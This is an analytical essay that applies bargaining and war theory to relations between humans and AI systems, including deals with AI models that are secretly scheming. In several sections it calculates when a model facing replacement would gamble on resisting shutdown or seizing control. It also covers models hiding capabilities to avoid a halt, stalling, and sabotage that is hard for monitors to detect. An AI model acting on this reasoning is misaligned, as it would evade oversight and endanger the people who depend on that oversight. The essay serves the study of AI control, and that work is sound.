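In the two-date example with $100 on each date, the rising side's chance of winning was going to increase from one in four to two in three, and the declining side preferred to fight for an expected $145. Suppose the rising side hands over today's $100 and also gives up enough strength to leave itself an even chance tomorrow. The declining side could then expect $45 from fighting tomorrow, for a total of $145, so it has no reason to attack today. The rising side can keep $55 tomorrow, which is $10 more than it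 would expect from fighting today.

States have often bargained in this way. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose fleet was on course to overtake Britain's, agreed to limits that meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul deliberately kept the French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, went further by putting coal and steel, two of the main inputs to war, under a joint authority that could monitor production and impose fines. Germany's economy could then grow without an uncontrolled shift in military power.

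Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are more common than the record indicates, because a state that expects its growth to provoke a war may quietly hold back. This is plausible but hard to test, since such restraint leaves little trace. Even the known cases show only that states negotiate over power, not that they would otherwise have fought.

Chadefaux also sets out several conditions under which the remedy fails:

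- A state cannot hand over knowledge, experience or morale. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets count mainly in combination with material ones, which a state can give up.
- Some capabilities come all at once, such as a first nuclear weapon. The rising side may then have to choose between conceding too little to prevent an attack and conceding so much that it becomes the declining side.
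- Strength given up to reassure one rival is also missing against every other rival.
- A later government may resume the build-up, and voters or officers may refuse to accept the concession. A would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930, after many on the right and in the army had condemned the London naval agreement as treason.

The two-period model ends before the rising side could rebuild what it gave up. Over a longer time, the rising side may later want to break a promise not to rebuild, unless the concession is hard to reverse. Scrapping a battleship is harder to reverse than pausing its construction.

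On the class reading, if humans can adjust the pace of AI progress, they can slow the growth themselves for as long as they control it, instead of waiting for the rising side to do so voluntarily. In Mohseni's model, humans either halt the transition or let it proceed, and an adjustable pace would give them choices in between. In the smooth-growth example, they could keep the cumulative condition from being met by spreading the rise over more than 16 years.

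Chadefaux's result also qualifies Goldstein's worry that an off-switch makes matters worse by weakening the AI system that accepts it. In Chadefaux's model, a concession that weakens the side making it saves the deal, provided it offsets growth that was about to happen anyway.

Rivalry is probably the most serious obstacle here. A company or government that slows its own systems falls behind competitors that do not. Chadefaux's three-player model shows that this can lead to war even when all players are fully informed, and a player loses more by conceding when it has more rivals.

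The remedy looks much less attractive on the single-model reading. The developer would have to give up strength by delaying the successor or leaving oversight unchanged. That would make the present system less likely to resist now but able to resist for longer, so a developer that doubts the system's goals has good reason to refuse.

### Conceding power in slices

In Chadefaux's main model, battleships affect the odds of winning a war but have no other value. Money, territory and computing power bring other benefits as well as strength, so a party that concedes them loses both. Fearon studies this case in his 1996 paper on territory, where one side can take land little by little without a war because the odds of winning change continuously with the territory held.

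These concessions add up very slowly. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and that war permanently lowers the conceding side's payoff by 0.05 of the flow. The side making the demands can then take 0.05 × (1 − δ) of the territory each period. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this is about 0.0025 a year, whether the parties meet yearly or monthly. At that rate, the demanding side would need about 160 years to raise its share from 0.2 to 0.6.

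That is a tenth of the 0.025 a year at which the cumulative condition stops holding. The two figures differ because, under the cumulative condition, the declining side collects all the benefits in the meantime, whereas in Fearon's model it gets only the territory it still holds. With these inputs, growth slower than 0.0025 a year allows a deal even on poor terms, and growth faster than about 0.025 rules one out on any terms. Between the two, the outcome depends on how generously the rising side shares the benefits in the meantime.

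The outcome of these small concessions depends on how much extra territory raises a side's chance of winning a war when the split is near even. If one extra point of territory adds less than a point to that chance, the concessions lead to a stable division. For instance, if it adds half a point and the costs are as above, the side making the demands ends up with 60%. If it adds more than a point, the side that starts out ahead, even slightly, gradually takes everything, or nearly everything, without a war. Fearon shows that this general pattern holds under almost any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight in any period.

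People who can set the pace of AI progress could therefore avoid conflict by conceding resources or authority in small enough steps, and still end up with almost nothing. Whether they do depends on how much a small advantage in resources improves the odds in a conflict, which nobody has measured for AI. If AI systems can use extra resources to improve themselves, small advantages are more likely to grow.

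Fearon assumes that both sides discount the future at the same rate. Chadefaux drops this assumption and finds that war can occur even when the odds respond continuously, if they respond steeply enough. War can occur when the declining side is patient and the rising side is impatient. The declining side wants a large share now to protect its future strength. The rising side could be compensated later for conceding it, but it puts little value on later compensation and refuses. Chadefaux guesses that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might fit this description, but warns that nobody can observe states' discount rates directly.

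This qualifies the class reading. When growth lies outside the bargain, the humans' patience matters most. When the parties bargain over power itself, the AI systems' patience matters too, and a deal is harder to reach if they discount the future steeply.

Fearon's paper also gives one of the few explicit statements of what a period is. In most bargaining models it is the time needed to answer an offer, and theorists let it shrink toward zero. Fearon points out in a footnote that shrinking it this way is not justified in his model, because a period must also be long enough for a state to turn its latest gains into military strength. That could take years for a state that has acquired a province, but it might take only hours for an AI system that has acquired more computing power.

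## When patience helps a deal and when it prevents one

Both the one-period and the cumulative condition are easier to meet when the discount factor is high, so patient parties are more likely to fight in these models. In the standard theory of cooperation, patience instead leads parties to keep their promises. Both results are correct, because the first applies when power is shifting and the second when it is stable.

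### Stable power

Suppose two traders meet in every period, and each can honor their bargain or cheat. Each gets 3 if both honor it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the partner gets 0. In a single meeting, a trader gets more by cheating whatever the partner does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now let the meetings go on indefinitely, and suppose each trader will cheat forever once the other has cheated. Honoring the bargain is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 at once and 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if δ is 0.5 or more. In general, if T is the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R the payoff when both are honest and P the payoff when both cheat, the traders can sustain honesty if

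δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a cheater gains at once, and the denominator is the gap between the temptation and the punishment.

In this game, a period is how long a cheater can profit before the partner responds. Since δ = exp(−ρh), the threshold of 0.5 allows periods of up to about 14 years at a discount rate of 5% a year, but only about eight months at 100% a year. Shorter periods therefore make honesty easier to sustain, provided a cheater's gain shrinks with the period.

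Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both traders always cheating is also an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) find in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that people in laboratory games are more likely to cooperate when an equilibrium can support cooperation.

Powell explains why the condition for failure never holds in an unchanging game like this one. Each period begins the same game again, so the amount a side can secure never rises. In the example, a trader can secure 1 per period by cheating. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 10 now and 10 again next period, or 9 in today's terms. The change is therefore −1. For the deal to fail, the change would have to exceed the bargaining surplus of 40 (the 60 that two honest traders would share, minus the 10 that each can secure alone). The surplus can never be negative,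 because any agreement has to give both sides at least what they can secure alone.

At δ = 0.4, Powell's condition still doesn't hold, yet the traders can't sustain honesty because they are too impatient. The condition identifies only failures caused by shifting power. Powell also considers the bad outcomes of repeated games a weak explanation of conflict when the players are patient, since they could have settled on a better equilibrium. They don't have that option when the shift in power is large enough.

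### Shifting power

Rearranging Powell's one-period condition gives a threshold of the same kind. Bargaining must fail if

δ > (p + d)/(p + Δ − r).

In the running example with two-year periods, the right side is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, so this deal fails when patience is above that. The two traders, by contrast, can cooperate when patience is above 0.5.

The two cases differ in when the gains and losses come. An honest trader gives up 2 now (3 instead of 5) and gains 2 in every later period (3 instead of 1). For the declining side, the most generous peace brings a gain now and a loss later. It gets the whole flow for the first two years but only 0.45 after that, compared with the 0.75 it expects from fighting. A higher δ gives more weight to the later periods, so it makes honest trade more attractive and peace less attractive.

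The cumulative condition lapses if the declining side's discount rate is above about 40% a year, a rate at which a dollar two years away is worth 45 cents. At the two-year date, the condition is exp(−2ρ) × 0.55 > 0.25, which holds for discount rates up to 39.4% a year. With frequent renegotiation, earlier dates count too, and at such high rates the best date for the test is about 1.8 years, which raises the limit to 39.6%.

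At discount rates between 40% and 80%, the deal can work if the declining side gets a large enough share of what peace saves. If the rising side makes every offer and keeps all of those savings, the rate has to be about 80% before one period's benefits can cover one period's decline.

Patience also helps cooperation less when one side will rarely be able to punish the other. Powell describes a model by de Figueiredo in which two political parties take turns in office at random. A party gets 1 in any period when only its own policy is in force, a smaller amount (say 0.7) when both parties' policies are, and nothing when only its rival's is. If each holds office half the time, each averages 0.5 by always overturning the other's policy. Patient parties can do better by leaving both policies in place, under the threat that a single breach will end the truce. But if one party holds office only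 a fifth of the time, its rival gets 0.8 by always overturning and only 0.7 by cooperating. Patience doesn't help then, because the weak party can seldom retaliate. When the weak party reaches office, it may lock in its policy, as Democrats tended to do in the American states.

### Impatience and the risk of replacement

A party may give little weight to the future because it prefers benefits now, or because it doubts it will still be there. For a deployed model, the second reason depends on the replacement hazard, λ, the expected yearly rate of retirement or replacement. At a hazard of 100% a year, the model will stay in service for one more year on average, with about a 37% chance of lasting longer than a year.

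Frechette and Yuksel (2016) note that a repeated game with a random chance of ending after each round is equivalent in theory to one with discounting. This holds only if the players' actions don't affect the chance of ending. Conflict can break the equivalence, because a model that won permanent control would no longer face replacement.

Suppose a model receives the whole flow of benefits while it remains in service and nothing of value afterward. Measured in years of benefits, peace is worth 1/(ρ + λ). Permanent control is worth 1/ρ, because only ordinary discounting applies to it. If a failed attempt leaves the model with nothing, gambling on control is the better choice when its chance of success exceeds

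ρ/(ρ + λ).

At a discount rate of 5% and a hazard of 100% a year, peace is worth less than one year of benefits and control is worth 20 years of benefits, so a chance of about 5% of gaining control is enough to justify giving up peace. If the hazard is 10% a year, the required chance rises to about 33%.

Pure impatience has the opposite effect, because it reduces the value of both peace and victory. The table gives the chance of success above which the gamble is worth taking.

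| Discount rate (ρ) | No replacement hazard | λ = 10% a year | λ = 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Never pays | 33% | 5% |
| 50% a year | Never pays | 83% | 33% |

A model with a discount rate (ρ) of 105% and no risk of replacement values peaceful service exactly as much as one with a discount rate of 5% and a replacement hazard (λ) of 100%. But the first has no reason to gamble on resistance, while the second would do so even with a fairly low chance of success. An experiment on a model's time preferences might reveal ρ, but λ depends on how the developer retires models.

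The 5% figure assumes that conflict itself imposes no loss on the model, that success ends the hazard at once, and that nothing after retirement matters to the model. If conflict imposes a lasting loss of 0.05 of the flow, win or lose, the threshold rises to about 10%. If control only reduces the hazard from 100% to 10% a year, the threshold is about 14%.

What happens after retirement matters more. If the model could count on benefits worth a fifth of the flow after it left service, or valued its successors' pursuit of its goals that much, the gamble would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above about 24%. More generous treatment during service can't achieve this, since the example already gives the model everything while it is in use. But promising benefits after retirement raises the commitment problem again, because the developer would have to keep the promise after the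 model had lost any means of enforcing it.

A modeller can easily count replacement twice. On the single-model reading of the running example, the deployed model's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over two years. One possible cause is that the model may have been replaced by then. A steady replacement hazard of about 35% a year would halve its expected chance in two years, even if it stayed just as strong while in service. Adding 35% to the discount rate as well would count the same replacement again, raising the rate from 5% to about 40%. That is almost exactly where the cumulative condition lapses, so the deal would wrongly seem possible. To avoid the error, the modeller can define the chance of winning for a model still in service and apply the hazard separately to the peaceful path.

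### When one side is more patient

Most of these models give both sides the same discount rate. When the rates differ, both sides can gain by trading over time. Suppose two parties split $100 equally today and again tomorrow, and one values tomorrow's dollar at 90 cents while the other values it at 50. Both gain if the impatient party takes an extra $25 today and gives up $40 tomorrow. The patient party's total rises from $95 to $106 in today's terms, and the impatient party's from $75 to $80. But when tomorrow comes, the impatient party already has its $25 and no longer has a reason to pay the $40, unless something enforces the bargain.

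Shifting power can enforce a deal if it moves in the same direction as the payments. In the running example, if both sides discount at 30% a year, the cumulative condition holds and the deal fails. If the declining side still discounts at 30% but the rising side discounts at only 5%, the rising side can agree to take nothing for about 5.3 years and 65% of the flow from then on. The declining side values this at about 0.87 of the flow, more than the 0.75 it expects from fighting. The rising side does at least as well by waiting as by fighting at any date, and once its larger share is due, it is strong enough to insist on it.

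When the rising side is the less patient one, both sides would gain if it took benefits early and made concessions later. But it would owe those concessions when it was strongest, so the declining side has no reason to believe it would make them. If the declining side discounts at 5%, it can get at most 0.50 of the flow from peace, however impatient the rising side is. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) cites Edelstein for a similar conclusion about states, that the incentive for preventive war is greatest when the declining state is patient and the rising one is not.

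Spaniel and colleagues also show that unequal patience can cause war even when power isn't shifting. In their model, a war takes time, and each side holds some share of the benefits until the fighting ends. A side that will probably lose may fight anyway to keep its share for longer.

For example, suppose a war lasts two years and costs each side 5% of the flow of benefits while it continues. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning and discounts at 5% a year. The weaker side discounts at 50% a year and holds 80% of the benefits during the fighting. At their own discount rates, war is worth about 74% of the flow to the stronger side and 55% to the weaker one. These add up to more than 100%, so no fixed division can give both sides as much as war would. If both discounted at 5%, the total would be slightly less than 100%, and a peaceful division would exist.

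Both sides would prefer a peaceful deal with the same timing as the war, in which the weaker side keeps 80% for two years and 20% afterward. But after two years, the weaker side would rather start a war and keep its larger share for longer. Letting the sides renegotiate during the war doesn't necessarily solve this. The problem disappears if wars end at once, because fighting then gains the weaker side no time, or if they never end, because the stronger side then never collects its winnings. In the example, the incentive to start a war is greatest when a war lasts a little under five years.

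Cases like the Sri Lankan civil war show that stalling can bring real benefits. The Tamil Tigers eventually lost, but for more than two decades they held territory with its own courts and bank. Such cases are weaker evidence that unequal patience caused the fighting, because Spaniel and colleagues have to infer patience from politics and from remarks by the participants.

This weakens the earlier conclusion that a short-sighted AI system is safer to bargain with. That conclusion holds if resistance succeeds or fails quickly. But a short-sighted system that could keep running and keep its resources during a long effort to remove it might resist even if it expected to lose.

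### Rights and repeated trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that the law could give humans and AI systems a reason to value a shared future. Under present law, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a one-time prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

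A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Without enforcement, their example of a sale has the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the trading game above. If a court makes a cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain and get 3 each.

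A single sale earns 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but sales can continue and an attack ends them. After 1,667 rounds, a party that sells every time has earned more than 5,000. The paper leaves out discounting and remarks that, in general, it would mean more rounds were needed. That holds only if the discount factor per round, δ, is above 0.9994, because endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is otherwise no more than 5,000. At 0.9995, the total passes 5,000 after about 3,600 rounds, but at 0.9993 it never does.

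In calendar time, the yearly value of trade matters, and splitting the same trade into more contracts changes nothing. At a discount rate of 5%, trade has to bring a party more than 250 a year to be worth more than the prize of 5,000 from a successful attack. If the party also faces a replacement hazard of 100% a year, which such an attack would end, the threshold rises to 5,250 a year. The right to sue for harm may therefore matter at least as much as the right to trade, because it could make an owner less willing to delete a system and so lower the hazard.

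The 1,667-round figure also rests on the unusual assumption that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 however long it has already traded, so attacking wipes out its earlier gains. An actual attacker would probably keep those gains. It would then compare 5,000 with the value of future trade only, and 1,667 rounds would always have to remain for trade to be the better choice. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. If both sides knew which round was last, they would attack in that round, so each would want to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the first round.

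Even when the interaction is open-ended, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein see this as a reason to grant AIs rights early. Humans would be giving up profits they could take from weak systems, and that sacrifice would make their intention to cooperate believable.

The argument also holds only if both sides keep gaining from trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans had nothing left to offer, AI systems would do best to seize their resources. They expect this to happen later than many people assume, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. This reasoning fails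 if the scarce resource is one that people also need to live, such as energy.

Mohseni replies that rights sustain trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the arrangement, and that some gain from trade isn't enough to keep humans well off. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans and has nothing to fear from conflict will give them at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it can produce 90% of its output alone, humans get at most a tenth. They remain better off than before AI only if they need less than that to match their earlier standard of living. They may get less if several groups can supply the same thing and undercut one another.

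If both sides can foresee when the AI will stop needing humans, that date acts like a known last round. Humans would have a reason to attack before it, and the AI would have a reason to attack before they did. Rights could bring the date closer, because a system that can own property can buy computing power and influence. Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to limit this, including a ban on AI systems improving their own capabilities without human oversight. Their case therefore depends on keeping the balance of power fairly stable. More trade gives both sides more to lose from conflict, but it doesn't remove the commitment problem if one side expects to outgrow the other.

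They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and a randomized trial found that Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This supports the claim that shared gains encourage peace, but in these cases each side still had something the other wanted.

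The table brings together the effects of patience, leaving replacement hazard aside. The figures for shifting power come from the running example.

| Power | Who is patient? | Effect on deals |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Both sides | Deals can be self-enforcing, though mutual cheating is also an equilibrium |
| Stable | Neither side | Cheating pays, so deals need an outside enforcer |
| Stable | One side only | Both would gain from trade over time, but the impatient side may not repay; if it is weak but would hold most of the benefits during a war, it may fight to stall |
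| Shifting | Both sides | The deal fails, for instance when both discount at 5% a year |
| Shifting | Declining side only | The deal fails, because the rising side would have to make its concessions when it is strongest |
| Shifting | Rising side only | A deal is easier, because the rising side can wait for a larger share that it will be able to enforce |
| Shifting | Neither side | Above about 40% a year a deal becomes possible on generous terms, and above about 80% even on poor ones |

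## What frequent renegotiation can undo

Frequent renegotiation keeps the shift in power between meetings small, but it also lets the parties reopen every term, including those the deal depends on. A developer that can revise its terms every month can also revise payments it has promised for future years.

### Promises that fall due late

Redwood Research's proposal for deals with "early schemers" relies on such a promise. An early schemer is a model that secretly pursues its own goals but has little chance (at most about 1%) of gaining lasting control, either by itself or through a successor. The developer would ask it to show evidence of its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and disclose the security flaws it knows about. In return, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees act for the model. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until people have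 better tools for judging whether the model kept its side of the deal.

Such a model has few good alternatives. More capable successors will soon make it obsolete, they may not share its goals, and it can't reach an agreement with a system that doesn't exist yet. According to Redwood Research, the main obstacle is that the model may not believe the offer. It has no legal standing to enforce a contract, and the developer will have received the benefit long before the payment is due.

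Suppose a developer wants a model's honest help for a year. The help is worth 3 a month to the developer and costs the model 1 a month. The developer offers either 2 at the end of each month or a single payment of 36 in five years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the installments are worth about 23 today and the single payment about 28, so a model that fully trusted the developer would choose to wait.

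Now suppose the developer reviews its promises every month, with a 2% chance of cancelling at each review. The late payment has about a 30% chance of surviving all 60 reviews, which reduces its value to about 8, less than the roughly 12 that the model gives up by helping. With installments, the model risks only one month's unpaid work, because it can stop helping as soon as a payment fails to arrive.

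This calculation assumes that each extra review adds a new chance of cancellation. If the risk comes from events such as a change of management, it depends on how many years pass, and reviewing the promise more often does not change it.

Installments also give the developer a reason to pay, so frequent payment helps even though frequent revision of promises doesn't. Once the year's help is over, the developer risks only its reputation by withholding the late payment. With open-ended monthly payments, each payment of 2 keeps a helper who brings in a net 1 a month. If the developer discounts at 5% and the replacement hazard is 100% a year, the future gain is worth about 12, or six times the installment. If it paid 24 once a year instead, its future gain would be only about 21, so it would do better by defaulting.

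An arrangement with a known last month has the same weakness as any game with a known last round. The developer has no reason to pay the final installment, and the model can predict this. Putting the last few installments in escrow at the start would solve the problem at little cost.

A deal that both sides can complete and verify within weeks mostly avoids the credibility problem, but the developer can use it to buy only what it can check in that time. Developers can often check evidence of misalignment that quickly, for instance when a model points out a real flaw in the company's security. The quality of safety research may take years to judge, and a developer can confirm only in hindsight that a model never tried to seize control. The payment also has to be hard to take back, since a developer that opens a bank account for a model can also withdraw the money.

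A developer can partly make up for a model's doubt about being paid by offering more. In the example, the model gives up 12 by helping and the developer gains 36, so some offer can work as long as the model puts its chance of being paid at one in three or higher. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly high offer may itself reduce credibility.

Escrow protects a late payment from the developer's monthly reviews, but the model still has to wait for it. If the escrowed money earns 5% a year, it keeps its value for a model that discounts at 5%, but loses about 99% of it over ten years for a model that discounts at 50%.

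The same weakness affects benefits promised for after retirement. In the earlier example, these benefits raised the chance of success needed to justify resistance from 5% to about 24%. If there is a 10% chance each year that the developer will cancel them, the needed chance falls to about 11%.

Early payments may make later promises more believable. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, would keep large resources away from AI systems until the world is much safer, but supports small, harmless payments now, such as giving $100 to a charity at a model's request. Nardo suspects that most of the credibility will come from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from legal or cryptographic devices. If so, staff changes could weaken a promise even if nobody rewrites the contract.

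### Less evidence in each period

Shorter periods also give each side less evidence about whether the other is keeping the deal. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter wait before the partners see the evidence. If partners observe each other's actions perfectly, all three have the same effect. If the evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is low.

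To see why, suppose cheating gains a partner g a year, or gh in a period of h years. The chance of a bad report is p per period if both partners are honest and q if one cheats. After a bad report, the partners may end their cooperation, which costs each of them X on average. This deters cheating if

(q − p)X ≥ gh.

Honest partners sometimes get bad reports too, and this costs each of them pX per period. Even with X as small as deterrence allows, the yearly cost is

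g/(q/p − 1).

The cost therefore depends on how much more likely a bad report is when someone cheats.

Suppose the payoffs of the two traders from the prisoner's dilemma are yearly amounts. Each trader gains 2 a year from cooperation (3 instead of 1) and would gain another 2 a year by cheating an honest partner (5 instead of 3). Suppose also that honest work produces nine visible successes a year, at random times, and that cheating by either trader cuts this to one. A bad report is a period with no successes.

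| Period | Chance of a bad report if both are honest | Chance if one cheats | Yearly cost to each honest trader | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1% | 61% | 0.04 | Yes |
| Three months | 11% | 78% | 0.31 | Yes |
| One month | 47% | 92% | 2.1 | No |
| One day | 98% | 99.7% | 90 | No |

With monthly or daily periods, the traders would lose more to false suspicion than the 2 a year that cooperation adds. They can't solve this by judging six months of daily results together, because if a success appeared in the first week, both would know they had passed the test and could cheat until the next one began.

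Keeping the results hidden until the end removes that opportunity. If the traders can change their behavior daily but see the record only every six months, each loses about 0.5 a year, and they still cooperate. That loss is larger than the 0.04 in the table because a trader can now cheat for a single day, which barely affects the record, so deterring cheating takes a harsher punishment.

Alarms work much better over short periods. Suppose there are nine alarms a year when someone is cheating and one a year when both traders are honest. Even in a very short period, an alarm is about nine times as likely if someone is cheating, and false suspicion reduces payoffs by only about 0.25 a year.

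Both kinds of evidence exist for AI systems. A model that steals data may set off an alarm, but one that quietly holds back on research shows up mainly through a lack of successes. Developers can therefore judge security breaches daily but need longer to judge research. They should act on an alarm at once to contain any harm, but leave decisions about rewards to a scheduled review of the whole record.

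The result doesn't apply if a monitor can see and understand everything a model does. It also assumes that the model's behavior responds to later consequences and that both sides see the same evidence, though usually only the developer sees the monitor's output.

Unlike a human partner, an AI model can also run as many copies at once. If 100 copies behave alike, one day of their work provides as much evidence as 100 days of one copy's work, which is enough to sustain cooperation in the example. But if one copy can cheat while the others stay honest, its cheating will barely show in the combined record.

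Noise does less damage if the evidence shows who cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) prove in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that almost any mutually acceptable outcome can be an equilibrium in this case, if discounting is low enough. Punishment can shift part of a suspected cheater's share to its partner without reducing the total. The theorem keeps the evidence in each period fixed as discounting falls, so it doesn't cover periods that shrink until they contain almost no evidence.

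Transfers also survive renegotiation better than shared punishments. If a breach cuts both traders' payoffs from 3 to 1, both would gain by agreeing to forgive it, and a cheater can foresee this. But a victim who instead receives part of the cheater's share has no reason to forgive the breach.

Concessions have a similar effect in Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025). Two players divide a surplus in each period and can pay a small cost to commit to a demand. Incompatible demands destroy that period's surplus, and if neither player commits, the last division applies again. A player who gives in once therefore starts the next round from a worse position. Pei proves that very patient players with low commitment costs can settle on each demanding half in almost every period, with almost nothing to gain from renegotiating. This is only one of the possible equilibria,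 and neither player's power grows in the model. A declining side has more to fear from precedent, because a concession it meant to last a month can become the starting point for the next round.

### Stalling while power grows

A rising side can also gain by delaying an agreement until it is stronger. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, asks why the other side sometimes tolerates the delay. In Dong's model, one state doesn't know whether its opponent is rising. Talks can stall by accident or because a rising opponent is deliberately delaying them. After a delay, the uncertain state either attacks or waits, and waiting lets a rising opponent complete its rise.

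Suppose accidents delay 45% of the talks that nobody is stalling, and the rise would increase what the state can get by fighting from 0.35 to 0.8. With the other values Dong uses for illustration, the opponent waits if it thinks there is less than a 44% chance that the state is rising. Because a rising state always stalls, a delay raises an initial estimate of 26% to 44%. The opponent therefore waits after a delay only if its initial estimate was below 26%.

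Dong also considers repeated delays. If the rise has a 10% chance of being complete in any round, each further delay without a visible rise doubles the odds that the state is stalling. An opponent that initially puts the probability of stalling at 10% raises it to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. If the opponent attacks once this probability exceeds 44%, the rising state can stall twice, but a third delay triggers an attack.

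Shorter rounds leave less time for stalling only if each delay needs a new excuse. In that case, stalling for two daily rounds delays things by only two days. But one long illness can explain 30 missed daily meetings as easily as one missed monthly meeting.

Dong illustrates the model with two negotiations involving Japan. In 1903, Russian diplomats blamed slow replies about Manchuria on bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holiday plans. Japan waited for months, concluded that Russia was using the time to build up its forces, and went to war in 1904. In 1915, the Chinese foreign minister Lu Tseng-Tsiang drew out talks on Japan's Twenty-One Demands by citing poor health and the need to consult the president. Japan saw little risk that China's position would improve and kept talking. Meanwhile, China leaked the demands to Britain and the United States, whose opposition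 led Japan to drop the worst of them. The cases fit the model, but Dong chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often suspicion decides the outcome.

On the single-model reading, the developer is the side that can stall. It can plausibly attribute delays to legal reviews and board meetings while a successor's training continues. A model that normally answers in seconds has fewer excuses. A rule that pauses the successor's training whenever talks run past an agreed date would remove most of the gain from stalling, provided the developer can't renegotiate that rule too.

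### Differences in speed and memory

A period counts as a round of bargaining only if each side can make an offer, understand the reply and remember what they agreed. The slowest party whose consent is needed sets the minimum length of a period. If a company's board meets monthly, the company can bind itself only once a month, even if its staff talk with a model every day. The model may still be able to act thousands of times between meetings.

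Memory usually gives the developer an advantage. Redwood Research notes that a model by default forgets a negotiation, while the humans keep what they learned from it. A model that reveals its misalignment and then rejects the offer gets nothing in return for that information. The developer can also make the same offer to a fresh copy. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of accepting a poor offer, the chance that at least one of 100 copies accepts is about 87%. Frequent renegotiation makes such repeated attempts easier, unless the rules limit them.

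The other copies of a model have to learn about a deal, however good it is. Redwood Research suggests letting the model write a summary for later prompts or, preferably, training it on documents about the deal. In Nardo's proposal, the AI promises, among other things, to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. When a reader objected that this requires an agent whose identity and intentions last for years, Nardo agreed that the systems of 2025 were nothing like that.

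A copy that hears about an earlier deal also has to decide whether to believe it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans control much of what a model remembers and perceives, and that developers routinely test models in invented situations. It proposes that companies never deceive models about deals, and that they choose a phrase to use only when everything they tell the model is true. Companies would block outside users from entering the phrase. They would also save models and records so they could later compensate a model that had helped them at its own expense. These rules would earn a company little trust if it could suspend them at its next monthly review.

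Two AI systems may not bargain in fixed rounds. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a model in which each system can commit to parts of its bargaining procedure at any time, and bargaining starts once each knows the other's full procedure. The wait before bargaining depends on how quickly the systems can make and verify commitments. A fast system might commit to a high demand before a slower one is ready. The slower one might then refuse to receive news of commitments, since a demand it never hears about can't influence it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because both systems may try it. The model leaves out the choices of human developers, so it applies only loosely to bargaining between people and AI.

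### A binding promise made early

In Mohseni's two-period model, wasteful halts to AI development disappear if the AI can commit in the first period to a later share. Whenever a share exists that both sides prefer to a halt, the AI commits to it and humans let development continue.

A numerical example suggests that such halts could be common without a binding promise. In the example, the AI's capability grows 50-fold between the periods, while its later bargaining power and independence from humans vary widely. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, 65% of the combinations of these values lead to a wasteful halt. At a weight of 0.8 out of 1, the share rises to 86%, because a fairly caring AI gives humans better terms in the first period, so they have more to lose. The share falls to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. These percentages are shares of the combinations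 of assumptions, not probabilities of a halt.

Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition. But the model's two periods have no stated length, so it can't show whether "early" means ten years or ten weeks before the shift.

The running example shows roughly how much humans can lose by waiting. On the class reading, humans who make a binding deal at the start can insist on at least 0.75 of the flow, their conflict value at that point. After six months, they can insist on only 0.65. At a discount rate of 5%, permanently losing 0.1 of the flow is equivalent to losing two years of the total benefits. Meeting more often during those six months wouldn't prevent the loss unless one of the meetings produced a binding deal.

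Frequent reviews can also encourage concealment. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities whatever its goals, unless it would lose too much by hiding them or evaluators are likely to detect the concealment. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

### Which terms to reopen and which to fix

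Reopening a term is fairly safe if both sides perform within the period and can check the result. It is dangerous if one side performs now and the other much later, or if the term exists to limit a future advantage.

| Term | Reopen or fix? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and pay for the coming month | Reopen often | Either side can stop after one month's loss |
| Payment for work already done | Fix | The developer already has the benefit |
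| Security measures | Reopen often | Threats change quickly, though better oversight also shifts power toward the developer |
| Dates and standards for judging the record | Fix | Short reviews may contain too little evidence |
| What happens when talks run late | Fix | The rising side could otherwise gain by stalling |
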